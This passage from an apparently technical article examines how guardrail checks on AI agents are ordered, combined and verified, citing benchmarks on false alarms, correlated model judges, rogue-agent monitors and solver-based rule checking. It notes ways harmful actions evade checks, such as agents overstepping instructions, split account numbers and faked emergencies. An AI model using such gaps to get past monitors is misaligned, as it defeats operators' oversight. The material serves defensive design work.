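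A system can also start several checks at once. The table uses the same invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Average time | Time if all three allow | Judge calls per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then classifier, then judge | 888 ms | 951 ms | 931 |
| All at once, waiting for every verdict | 900 ms | 900 ms | 1,000 |
| All at once, stopping at the first block | 840 ms | 900 ms | 1,000 |
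| Filter, then the other two at once, waiting for both | 883 ms | 901 ms | 980 |

Running all the checks at once makes allowed actions about 5% faster, but the company pays for every check on every action. When blocks are rare, the extra expense is also small, at 69 more judge calls per 1,000 actions. Running the filter first and then the other two checks together is a sensible compromise. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies the general problem of running tests in batches.

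Check times vary in practice, and a parallel system has to wait for the slowest check before it can allow an action. In a load test of *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, at least 90% of guardrail calls took less than 100 ms at every load tested, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1% took longer. If five parallel checks each had a 10% chance of exceeding 100 ms, independently of the others, 41% of actions would wait longer than 100 ms.

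*Guardrails Configuration*, NVIDIA's guide to its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, recommends running checks in parallel when they are independent and spend most of their time waiting for outside services. Checks that mainly use the processor may not get any faster. NVIDIA also warns against running checks in parallel if they rewrite content.

### Running checks beside the model

The larger saving comes from running checks while the agent's model is working, since the model often takes longer than the checks. The danger is that the agent may act before a check finishes. Products differ in how much they allow to happen in the meantime:

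| Product and mode | When the check runs | What can happen before a block |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, parallel (the default) | Beside the model and tools | The model uses tokens and tools may run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, blocking | Before the model | Neither |
| NeMo Guardrails, speculative generation | Beside the model | The model writes an answer, which the software discards |
| LiteLLM, `during_call` | Beside the model | The model provider receives the request |
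| LiteLLM, `pre_call` | Before the model | The provider receives nothing |

OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that tools may already have run when a parallel check triggers. Suppose a fraud check on a customer's message takes three seconds because an outside service is slow. The agent might find the statement and email it to the thief before the check halts the run. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too risky or expensive, so developers of agents that can do damage have to change the default.

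A tool guardrail, which runs just before a particular tool, can still stop the email in parallel mode. OpenAI's tool guardrails don't cover its hosted tools or the built-in tools for shell commands, computer control and file patches, so those tools need a separate check.

NeMo Guardrails' speculative generation is safer for text answers because the software holds the answer until the input checks have finished. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, and the operator pays for answers to them that are then thrown away. For the other 98%, the model starts without waiting for the checks. The feature is experimental and doesn't support streaming.

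LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to model providers. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, its `during_call` mode runs a check in parallel with the model call and holds the response until the check finishes, so the agent can't act on a tool call it hasn't received. But LiteLLM has already sent the request to the provider, so a check meant to keep account numbers from the provider is too late, even if it blocks the response. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* tells developers to use `pre_call` for masking, because edits made in parallel may not take effect before the request leaves.

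### How false alarms add up

Changing the order can save time, but it can't reduce the number of harmless actions that the checks block. A harmless action gets through only if every check allows it. If k independent checks each block a fraction f of harmless actions, together they block

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If five checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they block 9.6%. A task with 40 harmless actions gives them 200 chances to raise a false alarm. If errors are also independent from one action to the next, the checks interrupt about 98% of such tasks. Reducing this to 10% would require each check to wrongly block only about one harmless action in 1,900.

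The 9.6% false-alarm rate is close to the worst case for five such checks. It would be 10% if no two checks wrongly blocked the same action, and 2% if all five always wrongly blocked the same ones. The share of tasks interrupted depends more on whether false alarms are independent. If the checks blocked either all of a task's actions or none, they would interrupt only 9.6% of tasks, but the agent could take no action in those.

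Some false alarms recur at the same step. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a component that runs NeMo Guardrails before and after every model call in a LangChain agent. When the model requests a tool, the text part of its message is often empty, and NVIDIA warns that some model-based checks wrongly flag empty text. A block at this point ends the run, so the agent may fail at its first tool call in many tasks. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn off the output checks, but then they don't check the final answer either.

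A false alarm rate of 2% for one check is at the high end of recent measurements on ordinary prompts. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%) in *HE-Guardrail* (2026). On another set, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation model.

False alarm rates for agents' actions vary more. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested model judges on 379 harmless actions, and three Claude models wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of them. One version of Claude Sonnet flagged 6 of the actions in one test and 76 in another, apparently because of differences in test conditions, such as the number of actions per batch. A company therefore can't assume a published rate will apply to its own prompts and traffic.

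Measuring each check separately isn't enough either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven defences against prompts that try to make a model break its rules. They predicted from the defences' separate results that all seven together would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the combination refused 83%. They had tuned four of the seven to block only 1% of a different set of harmless instructions, and that tuning didn't carry over to these prompts. LiteLLM's `logging_only` mode allows testing on real traffic by recording what a check would have blocked without blocking anything.

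Even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false if harmful actions are rare. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, a model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alarms were correct in the test, where 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only 1% of runs were rogue, about 15% of its alarms would be correct. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from mainstream monitors were for safe runs.

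### Checks that miss the same actions

Companies accept extra false alarms because they expect each additional check to catch harmful actions that the others miss. If two checks err independently, the share of harmful actions that gets past both is the product of their miss rates. Yang tested this on 560 actions labelled for blocking, using four model judges and a set of 174 text-pattern rules.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
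|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of harmful actions that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. The two judges scored about 1.3, so the second adds roughly a third of what an independent check would. A judge paired with the pattern rules scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Using a judge from another company helped little, since a DeepSeek judge paired with the others scored between 1.3 and 1.4.

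A check's accuracy alone didn't predict how much it would add to the whole set. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the pattern rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company can therefore spend money improving one check without making the whole set safer.

These results favour mixing different kinds of check, but they have limits. The pattern rules missed 53% of harmful actions in an area they weren't written for, mainly cloud and software infrastructure. On another team's collection of risky shell scripts, every check missed most cases, and the rules and judges were much less independent of each other. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

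One benefit of correlation is that checks that err together raise fewer separate false alarms. Pollanen (2026) calculated this in *The Price of Correlated Tests* for tests that an AI model must pass before release, where the arithmetic is the same. If 20 independent tests each wrongly fail 5% of good models, only 36% of good models pass them all. With a correlation of 0.3 between the tests' underlying scores, 56% pass. But if each test misses 30% of bad models, the correlation also raises the chance that a bad model passes all 20 from almost zero to about 0.1%. A company that replaces a second model judge with a different kind of check should therefore expect better protection and, for the same individual error rates, more false alarms.

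### Reducing the cost of a false alarm

Letting a slower check overrule a fast one can reduce false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode does this, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A fast filter answers yes or no, and only the actions it flags go to a second stage, where the same model reasons before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. If errors are independent, the share of harmless 40-action tasks with at least one false block falls from 97% to 15%.

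The two stages block an action only if both flag it, so this setup changes how the checks' results are combined as well as saving compute. It lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. That sample is small, but the miss rate also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* supports the same arrangement and describes it as moving from a fast filter to a "stricter" one. This is misleading, because the strict filter runs only on requests the fast filter blocks, and it can only confirm or cancel the block. The pair is therefore more lenient than either filter alone. LiteLLM also suggests running the same check again after a failure. This helps with network errors, but it gives a harmful request a second chance to pass a judge whose answers vary.

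Another way is to make each false alarm less disruptive. In a test of *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate computers, stopping the agent at every alarm reduced the share of tasks it fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing the flagged runs off instead avoided the loss. When Claude Code denies an action, it gives the agent a reason so the agent can try a safer approach. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. An agent would reach 20 false denials after about 5,000 harmless actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but after about 208 at 9.6%.

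Sending every alarm to a person can weaken the human check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Still, if five checks together send 9.6% of harmless actions to the same employee, they will have reviewed 50 false alarms after about 520 harmless actions and may then approve a harmful one.

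## Rule conflicts resolved by a language model

In the designs described so far, ordinary code turns the checks' verdicts into a decision. A company can instead put its whole written policy into one prompt and ask a language model for a single verdict. If the prompt contains Rule A, Rule B and the fraud team's block, the model has to determine which apply to the statement email and which one prevails. Part of the combining rule then comes from the model's training. Nobody can read that part, so the company can only learn how it behaves by testing the model.

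### Stated and inferred precedence

A policy can state which rule takes precedence, for example "Rule B overrides Rule A". The model then only has to recognize that both apply and follow the instruction. If the policy lists the two rules without ranking them, the model also has to infer the ranking. It might favour the narrower rule, the stricter one or the one listed first, and its verdict won't show which of these criteria it used.

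Telling a model which instructions take precedence doesn't guarantee that it will follow that order. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, added an explicit priority order to the prompt and found no noticeable improvement. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 open-weight models instructions numbered by priority and told them that lower numbers take priority. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, the share that followed the right one ranged from 51% for a very small model to 98.5% for a much larger one that reasoned before answering. But when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures, no model followed the right instruction at least 95% of the time, even with only two priority levels.

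The models also rarely reported a conflict. When two unranked instructions clashed, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the problem or hedged.

### SafePyramid

The models in those tests were carrying out instructions. A safety check has a different job, which is to judge someone else's behaviour against a policy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this by giving models a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a numbered policy, and asking which rules the chatbot had violated. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy and fraud. Each comes with three policies:

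- *Level 0* has about 16 rules that a model can judge one at a time. Some are distractors, which concern the same topic but don't come into play.
- *Level 1* keeps those rules and adds about 13 that modify them. An exception waives a rule in certain circumstances and sets a substitute requirement. A conditional rule makes another rule stricter.
- *Level 2* has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory framework so that models can't rely on what they know about real policies.

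The added rules give the number of the rule they modify, so the benchmark tests stated precedence and not inferred precedence.

In one conversation, a startup founder wants to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. The chatbot gives general steps and a code sample, and repeatedly recommends consulting a lawyer. It violates six rules at Level 0 and seven at Level 1, but only three rules are on both lists.

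| Rule, in brief | Level 0 | Level 1 | Reason for the Level 1 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 9: no code, third-party sharing advice or cloud services for avoiding consent | Violated | Violated | Exceptions exist, but they need documents the user never supplied |
| 17: no steps for collecting sensitive voice data without prompts | Violated | Waived | The user mentions children, which triggers Rule 18 |
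| 18: give those steps together with a way to verify parental consent | Not in policy | Violated | The chatbot described no such method |
| 3: no database design for avoiding consent checks | Violated | Waived | The user cites a boss, which triggers Rule 20 |
| 20: give the design, but warn that the boss's claim needs legal verification | Not in policy | Violated | The chatbot's warning was too weak |
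| 12: no anonymization methods for avoiding consent | Violated | Waived | Rule 19 permits them with a caveat, which the chatbot gave |
| 7: no code without advice to consult a professional | Followed | Violated | Rule 24 also requires a warning about legal penalties |
| 13: no advice on other people's recordings without recommending legal review | Followed | Violated | Rule 25 also requires telling the user to delete the recordings |

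Some of these exceptions would be strange in a real policy. Rule 18 lets the chatbot give the steps because children are involved, which most companies would treat as a reason for more caution. A model that relies on its own sense of what a policy should require will get such cases wrong, so a company with more natural exceptions might get better results.

### From single rules to interacting rules

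Zhang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models and five guard models, which are trained specifically to judge content. Three of the guard models can't return a list of violated rules. The table shows how often each of the others identified exactly the right set.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
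| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4% | 30.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2% | 31.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 48.7% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B (guard) | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
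| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B (guard) | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Every model did worse at Level 1, partly because there were more rules. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule independently and with equal accuracy, its 54.0% on 16 rules would imply about 96% accuracy per rule. At that rate, it would score about 33% on 29 rules. It scored 35.3%, so the added rules alone could explain its drop, without any special difficulty with exceptions. By the same rough calculation, Grok 4.3 should have scored about 32% and the larger guard model about 18%. Both scored far lower, so interacting rules seem to cause them extra trouble. At Level 2, even GPT-5.5 scored less than half of the 28% that the calculation predicts.

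In a second test, each question covered one rule and included the relevant part of the policy. The larger guard model's Level 1 score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of a whole policy. If each exception names the rule it waives, a company's software can group the related rules and ask the model about each group separately, though this takes many more model calls. Software can't easily do this if the policy doesn't specify which rules take precedence.

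At Level 1, most models made more mistakes with exceptions than with any other kind of rule. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase matched it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A judge could make the same mistake with the statement email if it saw the words "verified address" and applied Rule B, even though the address belongs to a different customer.

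These scores don't measure how often a model would wrongly allow or block something. In the voice-recording conversation, the chatbot breaks the policy at both levels, so a judge that named the wrong rules could still be right to block it. An exact match also depends on every label in the answer key. Language models wrote the policies and set the labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match the whole set in about 75% of Level 1 cases. The benchmark has no human score for comparison, and developers have released stronger models since.

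### Telling the model to respect priorities

A company might try to improve a judge by adding an instruction about priorities to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compared 72 system prompts on 13 models. One family of prompts prioritized the instruction hierarchy, telling the model to follow the highest-priority instruction in a conflict. Other families prioritized refusing, answering or asking for clarification.

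A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become better at recognizing harmful requests, or only that it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

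d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mostly changed c. After controlling for model and prompt clarity, prompt family accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in c but only 8.0% of that in d′. The average c was 0.553 under answer-first prompts and 0.302 under refuse-first prompts. With d′ held at 2.4, close to the study's averages, this drop in c raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% for harmless ones. More explicit prompts also made models refuse more, without significantly changing d′.

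Hierarchy-first prompts raised the share of responses that visibly deferred to a higher-priority instruction from 1.3% to 9.1%. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that these prompts didn't improve discrimination, but they tested this on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Most of those involve no conflict between instructions, so a hierarchy prompt had little chance to help. The increase is also weak evidence of better conflict resolution, because the model that classified the responses wasn't given the requests and so couldn't be used to check whether a response had followed the right instruction.

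The study tested models that answer users, but a model judge may well react the same way. A company that adds "if in doubt, deny" to a judge's prompt should therefore measure wrongly blocked actions as well as harmful ones that get through.

### Order and position in the prompt

Reordering the rules in a policy can change a model's verdict even when the wording stays the same. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) shuffled the rules in policies given to four models and found that verdicts stayed consistent between 66% and 89% of the time. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed for custom policies, from 81.7% to 74.2%. It raised another guard model's accuracy from 60.7% to 67.1%, which is also a concern because the order shouldn't have mattered.

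Li and colleagues also took unsafe content and deleted only the rules it violated from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard switched to "safe" in 36% of these cases. A small general-purpose model switched in 64%, or 82% with reasoning turned on. The models often seemed to apply a general idea of harm instead of the policy in the prompt. Writing "Rule B overrides Rule A" won't reliably help if the judge's verdict doesn't depend on Rule A.

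Whether a model follows the earlier or the later of two conflicting instructions depends on the model and the layout. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time and usually favored the later one. When a company policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model tested followed the later instructions in most cases. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the cases where they acted at all.

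Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models a series of updates to the same information. In every model, old values interfered with recalling new ones more than the reverse. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when models scored text against a rubric, some preferred the first position, some the last, and others were fairly balanced.

OPS5 resolves rule conflicts with a documented procedure that prefers the newest facts and ignores the order of the rules. A language model that follows the later of two messages behaves somewhat similarly, but the order of the rules can change its verdict. Nobody chose the model's preference for a position, and it can reverse when a developer moves an instruction into another message.

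One precaution is to ask the judge several times with the material in different orders. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, varied the order of the evidence given to seven model judges that authorize agents' actions. Six changed their decision on at least 17% of proposed actions when only the order changed. Requiring three orders to agree cut contradictory decisions from 3–47% of proposals to at most 2%. It also tripled the number of model calls and left 5–65% of proposals undecided, depending on the judge. The same method should work for the order of rules, as long as the system denies undecided actions or sends them to a person.

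### Hard rules that override the model

Many companies use both a model judge and fixed rules written in code, and must decide what happens when the two disagree. Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step programs reliably, lets the rules override the model in its *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. The model first classifies a piece of text as "safe", "review" or "block". Code then searches the text for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. A match raises the verdict to "block", and no rule can lower a verdict, so this is deny-overrides with the model as one of the checks.

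In Temporal's example, a message praises a product and gives an email address for "a special deal". The model classifies it as safe, but the hard rule blocks it. The log records the model's reasoning alongside the rule's, so a reviewer can see that the two verdicts conflicted. But if the model's verdict is "block", the code returns it without running the hard rules, so the log doesn't show whether they would also have blocked the message.

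The hard rule gives the same answer every time, and once it matches, nothing else in the message can change the result. A model can make mistakes or be misled by instructions hidden in the text it is judging. But the rule matches text literally. It would block a customer who writes "please use my new address" and includes the address, and a typical pattern would miss "john dot doe at example dot com". A model can probably handle both messages correctly, though it may not every time.

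Temporal's arrangement suits absolute bans. It blocks every false match and can't correct a model that blocks too much. To let the model excuse some matches, a company has to give up part of the guarantee, for example by having the rule return "ask a person" instead of "deny".

### PL-Guard: model judgments, explicit rules

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, divide the work differently. The model judges only the facts, and a program in ProbLog, a language for rules with uncertain facts, draws the conclusion:

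1. A language model writes a draft answer to the user's request.
2. For each fact the policy uses, such as "the request seeks help with cyber abuse", the system asks a model whether it is true and converts the model's scores for "True" and "False" into a probability.
3. ProbLog calculates the probability that each rule applies. One rule finds a harmful answer if the request concerns cyber abuse and the draft gives practical steps.
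4. If any rule about harmful answers exceeds 0.5, the system recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if a rule about needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. If neither does, it recommends keeping the draft.
5. The language model writes the final answer using that recommendation.

Step 4 is an explicit combining rule in which safety takes priority, and anyone can read or change it.

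One user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the draft answer was a refusal. The model assigned a probability of 0.867 to a refusal and 0.621 to a harmless context. Their product is about 0.54, so the system recommended answering.

Multiplication also makes rules with many conditions harder to trigger. Two conditions at 0.75 each give 0.56, but three give 0.42, which is below the threshold. A narrow exception like Rule B could therefore fail because it has more conditions, which is the opposite of letting the more specific rule win. A company can reduce the problem by checking facts, such as whether an address is verified, with database lookups and leaving only matters of judgment to the model.

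Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Another language model evaluated the answers.

| Method | Unsafe prompts that got harmful help | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the model judge, but it also limited 23 more harmless ones. Whether preventing those harmful answers justifies the added limits depends on the harm involved. All four methods used the same fairly small 2024 model, and the results might compare differently with a stronger one.

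The explicit rules can't correct a wrong fact. When a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, the model gave the request only a 0.06 probability of being harmful, and under the rules that figure correctly led to the draft being approved. The benchmark labels the prompt unsafe, although the answer only directed the user to the proper government office, which Chatterji and colleagues consider arguably safe. Because the probabilities are recorded, developers can locate the problem and try adding facts about authorization and other people's records, which is a more specific repair than rewording a judge's prompt.

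### Soft policies against hard access rules

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, argues that companies should enforce a policy in code whenever it is concrete enough. "This agent may not delete the database" belongs in an access control system, while "avoid flattering the user" needs a model because no exact test exists. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for writing a concrete ban into a prompt and relying on the model to obey it. The prompt can guide an agent, but it doesn't stop a prohibited action.

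A soft content policy can conflict with a hard access rule. In Baracaldo's example, an access rule forbids an agent from sending email, while another policy requires it to message an emergency contact if a user may harm themselves. Some products choose the policy whose text most resembles the user's request, so the outcome depends on an approximate measure of similarity. Others use deny-overrides or let a model resolve the conflict. According to Baracaldo, none of these methods gives formal guarantees for such conflicts.

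If the access system works, deny-overrides guarantees that the agent can't send the email in this case, whatever the model concludes. But the agent could then fail in its duty to the user, and someone could die because it obeyed the ban.

Hospitals handle a similar problem with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open a medical record that is normally off limits. An agent could have the same kind of exception, but a model would probably have to decide whether the situation is an emergency. The hard rule would then be only as reliable as that judgment, and an attacker could try to fake an emergency to get an email sent. The company can limit the damage by setting the rest of the exception in code, so that the agent can send only a prewritten message to the contact already on file.

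## Finding conflicts before deployment

All the methods described so far settle a conflict when an action triggers it. A company can instead search its rules for possible conflicts before deployment and have the rules' owners resolve each one. The billing team would then learn that Rule B clashes with Rule A before any customer asked for a statement.

### Rule checkers for expert systems

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatments. A program for checking its rules, which Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, dates from 1982. It looked for four faults:

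- *Conflict*: two rules apply in the same situation but give conflicting results.
- *Redundancy*: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- *Subsumption*: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the broader rule applies whenever the narrower one does.
- *Missing rule*: a situation needs a conclusion, but no rule supplies one.

The program grouped the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment. For each group, it made a table of every combination of conditions and the result each rule gave. One table, for the drug cytoxan, had three conditions with two values each, so it had eight combinations. One pair of rules gave different doses for the same combination, another pair gave the same dose, and two combinations had no rule.

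The program also had to account for how ONCOCIN chose between rules. One default rule gave a different dose from an ordinary rule, but the program didn't report a conflict, because ONCOCIN used defaults only when the ordinary rules failed. A checker for agent rules would similarly need to account for any declared override.

The program found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues don't report how many faults it found. They regarded only conflicts as definite errors. A redundant rule may do no harm until someone edits one copy and forgets the other, and a "missing" rule may concern an impossible case, such as a pregnant man. The program therefore listed suspected faults for an expert to judge.

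In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) describe a similar program called CHECK, which they used on a wide variety of expert systems built with a Lockheed toolkit. CHECK also looked for circular chains of rules, conclusions that no rule could reach, and "dead-end" conditions, which nothing in the system could satisfy. A dead end is dangerous in a safety rule. If Rule A depends on a field called "contains an account number" and no filter fills in that field, the rule never blocks anything.

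### Asking a solver for a witness

A table of every combination doubles in size with each yes/no condition, so 30 conditions would need more than a billion rows. A solver avoids listing them. It is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. To find a conflict, a developer does the following:

1. Define the fields that describe an event and the values each field can have.
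2. Write each rule's conditions as a formula over those fields.
3. Take two rules whose verdicts are incompatible and join their formulas with "and".
4. Ask the solver for an event that makes the joined formula true.
5. If the solver finds one, send it to the rules' owners as a witness. If it proves that there is none, the two rules can't conflict.

For the running example, the formulas are:

- Rule A denies if *number = yes*.
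- Rule B allows if *type = statement* and *recipient = customer* and *verified = yes*.

The joined formula requires all four conditions, and the solver returns an event that meets them: a statement containing an account number, going to the customer's own verified address. This witness is the email from the running example. The two owners can then decide whether that specific email should go out.

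Suppose Rule B should take precedence when both rules apply. Rule A's owner adds "unless Rule B's conditions are met", and the developer runs the solver again. The formula joining the two rules' conditions now requires Rule B's conditions to be both true and false, so no event can satisfy it.

The solver then compares Rule B with the other deny rules. For the fraud team's block, it returns a case in which a statement goes to a verified address on an account that a thief may have taken over. The billing team didn't need to know about the fraud rule to find this conflict. It can remove this one too by adding "and the account isn't under suspicion" to Rule B.

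The problem of ONCOCIN's pregnant men also arises here, because the solver uses only the facts that the developer has written down. If the company stops printing account numbers on statements, for example, the solver will still return a statement with an account number until someone adds the new fact as a constraint.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Any conflict between an allow and a deny involves a pair of rules, so the software only has to compare each allow rule with each deny rule. At one millisecond per pair, a computer could compare even XCON's 19 million pairs of rules in just over five hours.

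### VEPA: a model proposes rules and a verifier rejects conflicts

*VEPA* applies this check to rules that a language model writes while an agent is in use. Each update goes through four stages:

1. The model receives the guardrail's recent mistakes and proposes changes. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. A verifier rejects any proposal that is malformed or creates a conflict. It returns the witness, which the model receives with later attempts. The model gets up to 30 attempts per update.
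3. The software selects the proposal that best balances fixing the mistakes against preserving earlier correct decisions.
4. Each new rule stays inactive until enough labelled events support it. It needs 13 supporting events if none contradict it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

If no active rule covers an event, the system can ask a model judge.

By the final update, the active rules covered 80% to 89% of events in three benchmarks. The researchers scored decisions with F1, which here runs from 0 to 1 and weights allowing and refusing equally. On these covered events, *VEPA* scored 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternatives. In a mixture of all three benchmarks, its updates made 3.8% of previously correct decisions incorrect, compared with 8.5% for a guardrail that stores its lessons as text.

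Removing the verifier lowered the F1 score by 0.13, more than removing either of two other components. But the verifier checks for both malformed rules and conflicts, so this result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding conflicts.

The design has two weaknesses for safety rules. The first is that the model can remove a conflict by narrowing or deleting the deny rule. The software penalizes this only if the change causes a wrong decision on a past event. A company could prevent it by locking human-written deny rules, so that the model has to narrow its own proposal instead.

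The second weakness is the low standard of evidence. With thirteen supporting events, the chance that a rule's error rate is below 5% is only about even. Under the same statistical model, 95% confidence would take 58 events with no contradictions. The paper suggests stricter settings for allow rules when wrongly allowing an action is worse than wrongly blocking one.

### AutoCedar: a reviewed target for generated policies

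*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) involves a reviewer before the model writes any policy. It produces policies in Cedar, a language in which any "forbid" overrides any "permit".

A model first splits the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each one. Software then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow. Next, the model writes a policy, and a solver checks that it includes every floor and stays within every ceiling. If a check fails, the model is told whether to loosen or tighten the policy and usually gets a counterexample. The model can't change the floors or ceilings.

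In one example, a musician lets band members and the producer download any track that isn't under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloaded an embargoed track.

If requirements contradict each other, the system sends them back for review instead of silently letting the deny win. But its automatic test detects only a permission whose conditions can never all be true. If Rule B covered only statements that contain an account number, Rule A would forbid every email that B permits, and the test would detect the contradiction. If some statements have no account number, the permission still covers those, so the test passes and the target bans all the others. The reviewer would have to notice this partial conflict in the map of which requirements restrict which permissions.

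With ready-made floors and ceilings, the system found a passing policy for all 221 tasks in a benchmark. In a harder test, it started from 200 written requirements, each paired with a known correct policy. It produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all their own checks, but the checks themselves were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the only fault was a floor that included requests the correct policy denies. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so it isn't clear how many of these errors people would catch.

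### Limits of checking rules

A conflict-free policy can be wrong even without a faulty target. A policy with one rule that allows everything has no conflicts.

Verification also assumes that an event's fields are correct, so it can't catch a filter that misses an account number or a language model that misreads the event. *VEPA* records missing information as "unknown" and treats that as an ordinary value. An allow rule for recipients who are "not external" therefore also applies when the recipient is unknown, unless it excludes "unknown" as well.

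*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar limit. It proves that an agent's software can't reach an unsafe state, but the proof fails if the software's starting record contains an approval that no person gave.

A classifier or model judge has no written conditions to translate into a formula. A developer can represent its verdict as a yes/no field, but the solver must then treat either verdict as possible for any event. It will correctly but uselessly report that a judge able to deny actions conflicts with every allow rule.

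### Actions that are safe only separately

Rule analysis checks one event at a time, but some policies apply to several events together. Suppose an agent sends the first eight digits of an account number in one email and the last eight in the next. If Rule A matches only full account numbers, it applies to neither email, and no rules conflict.

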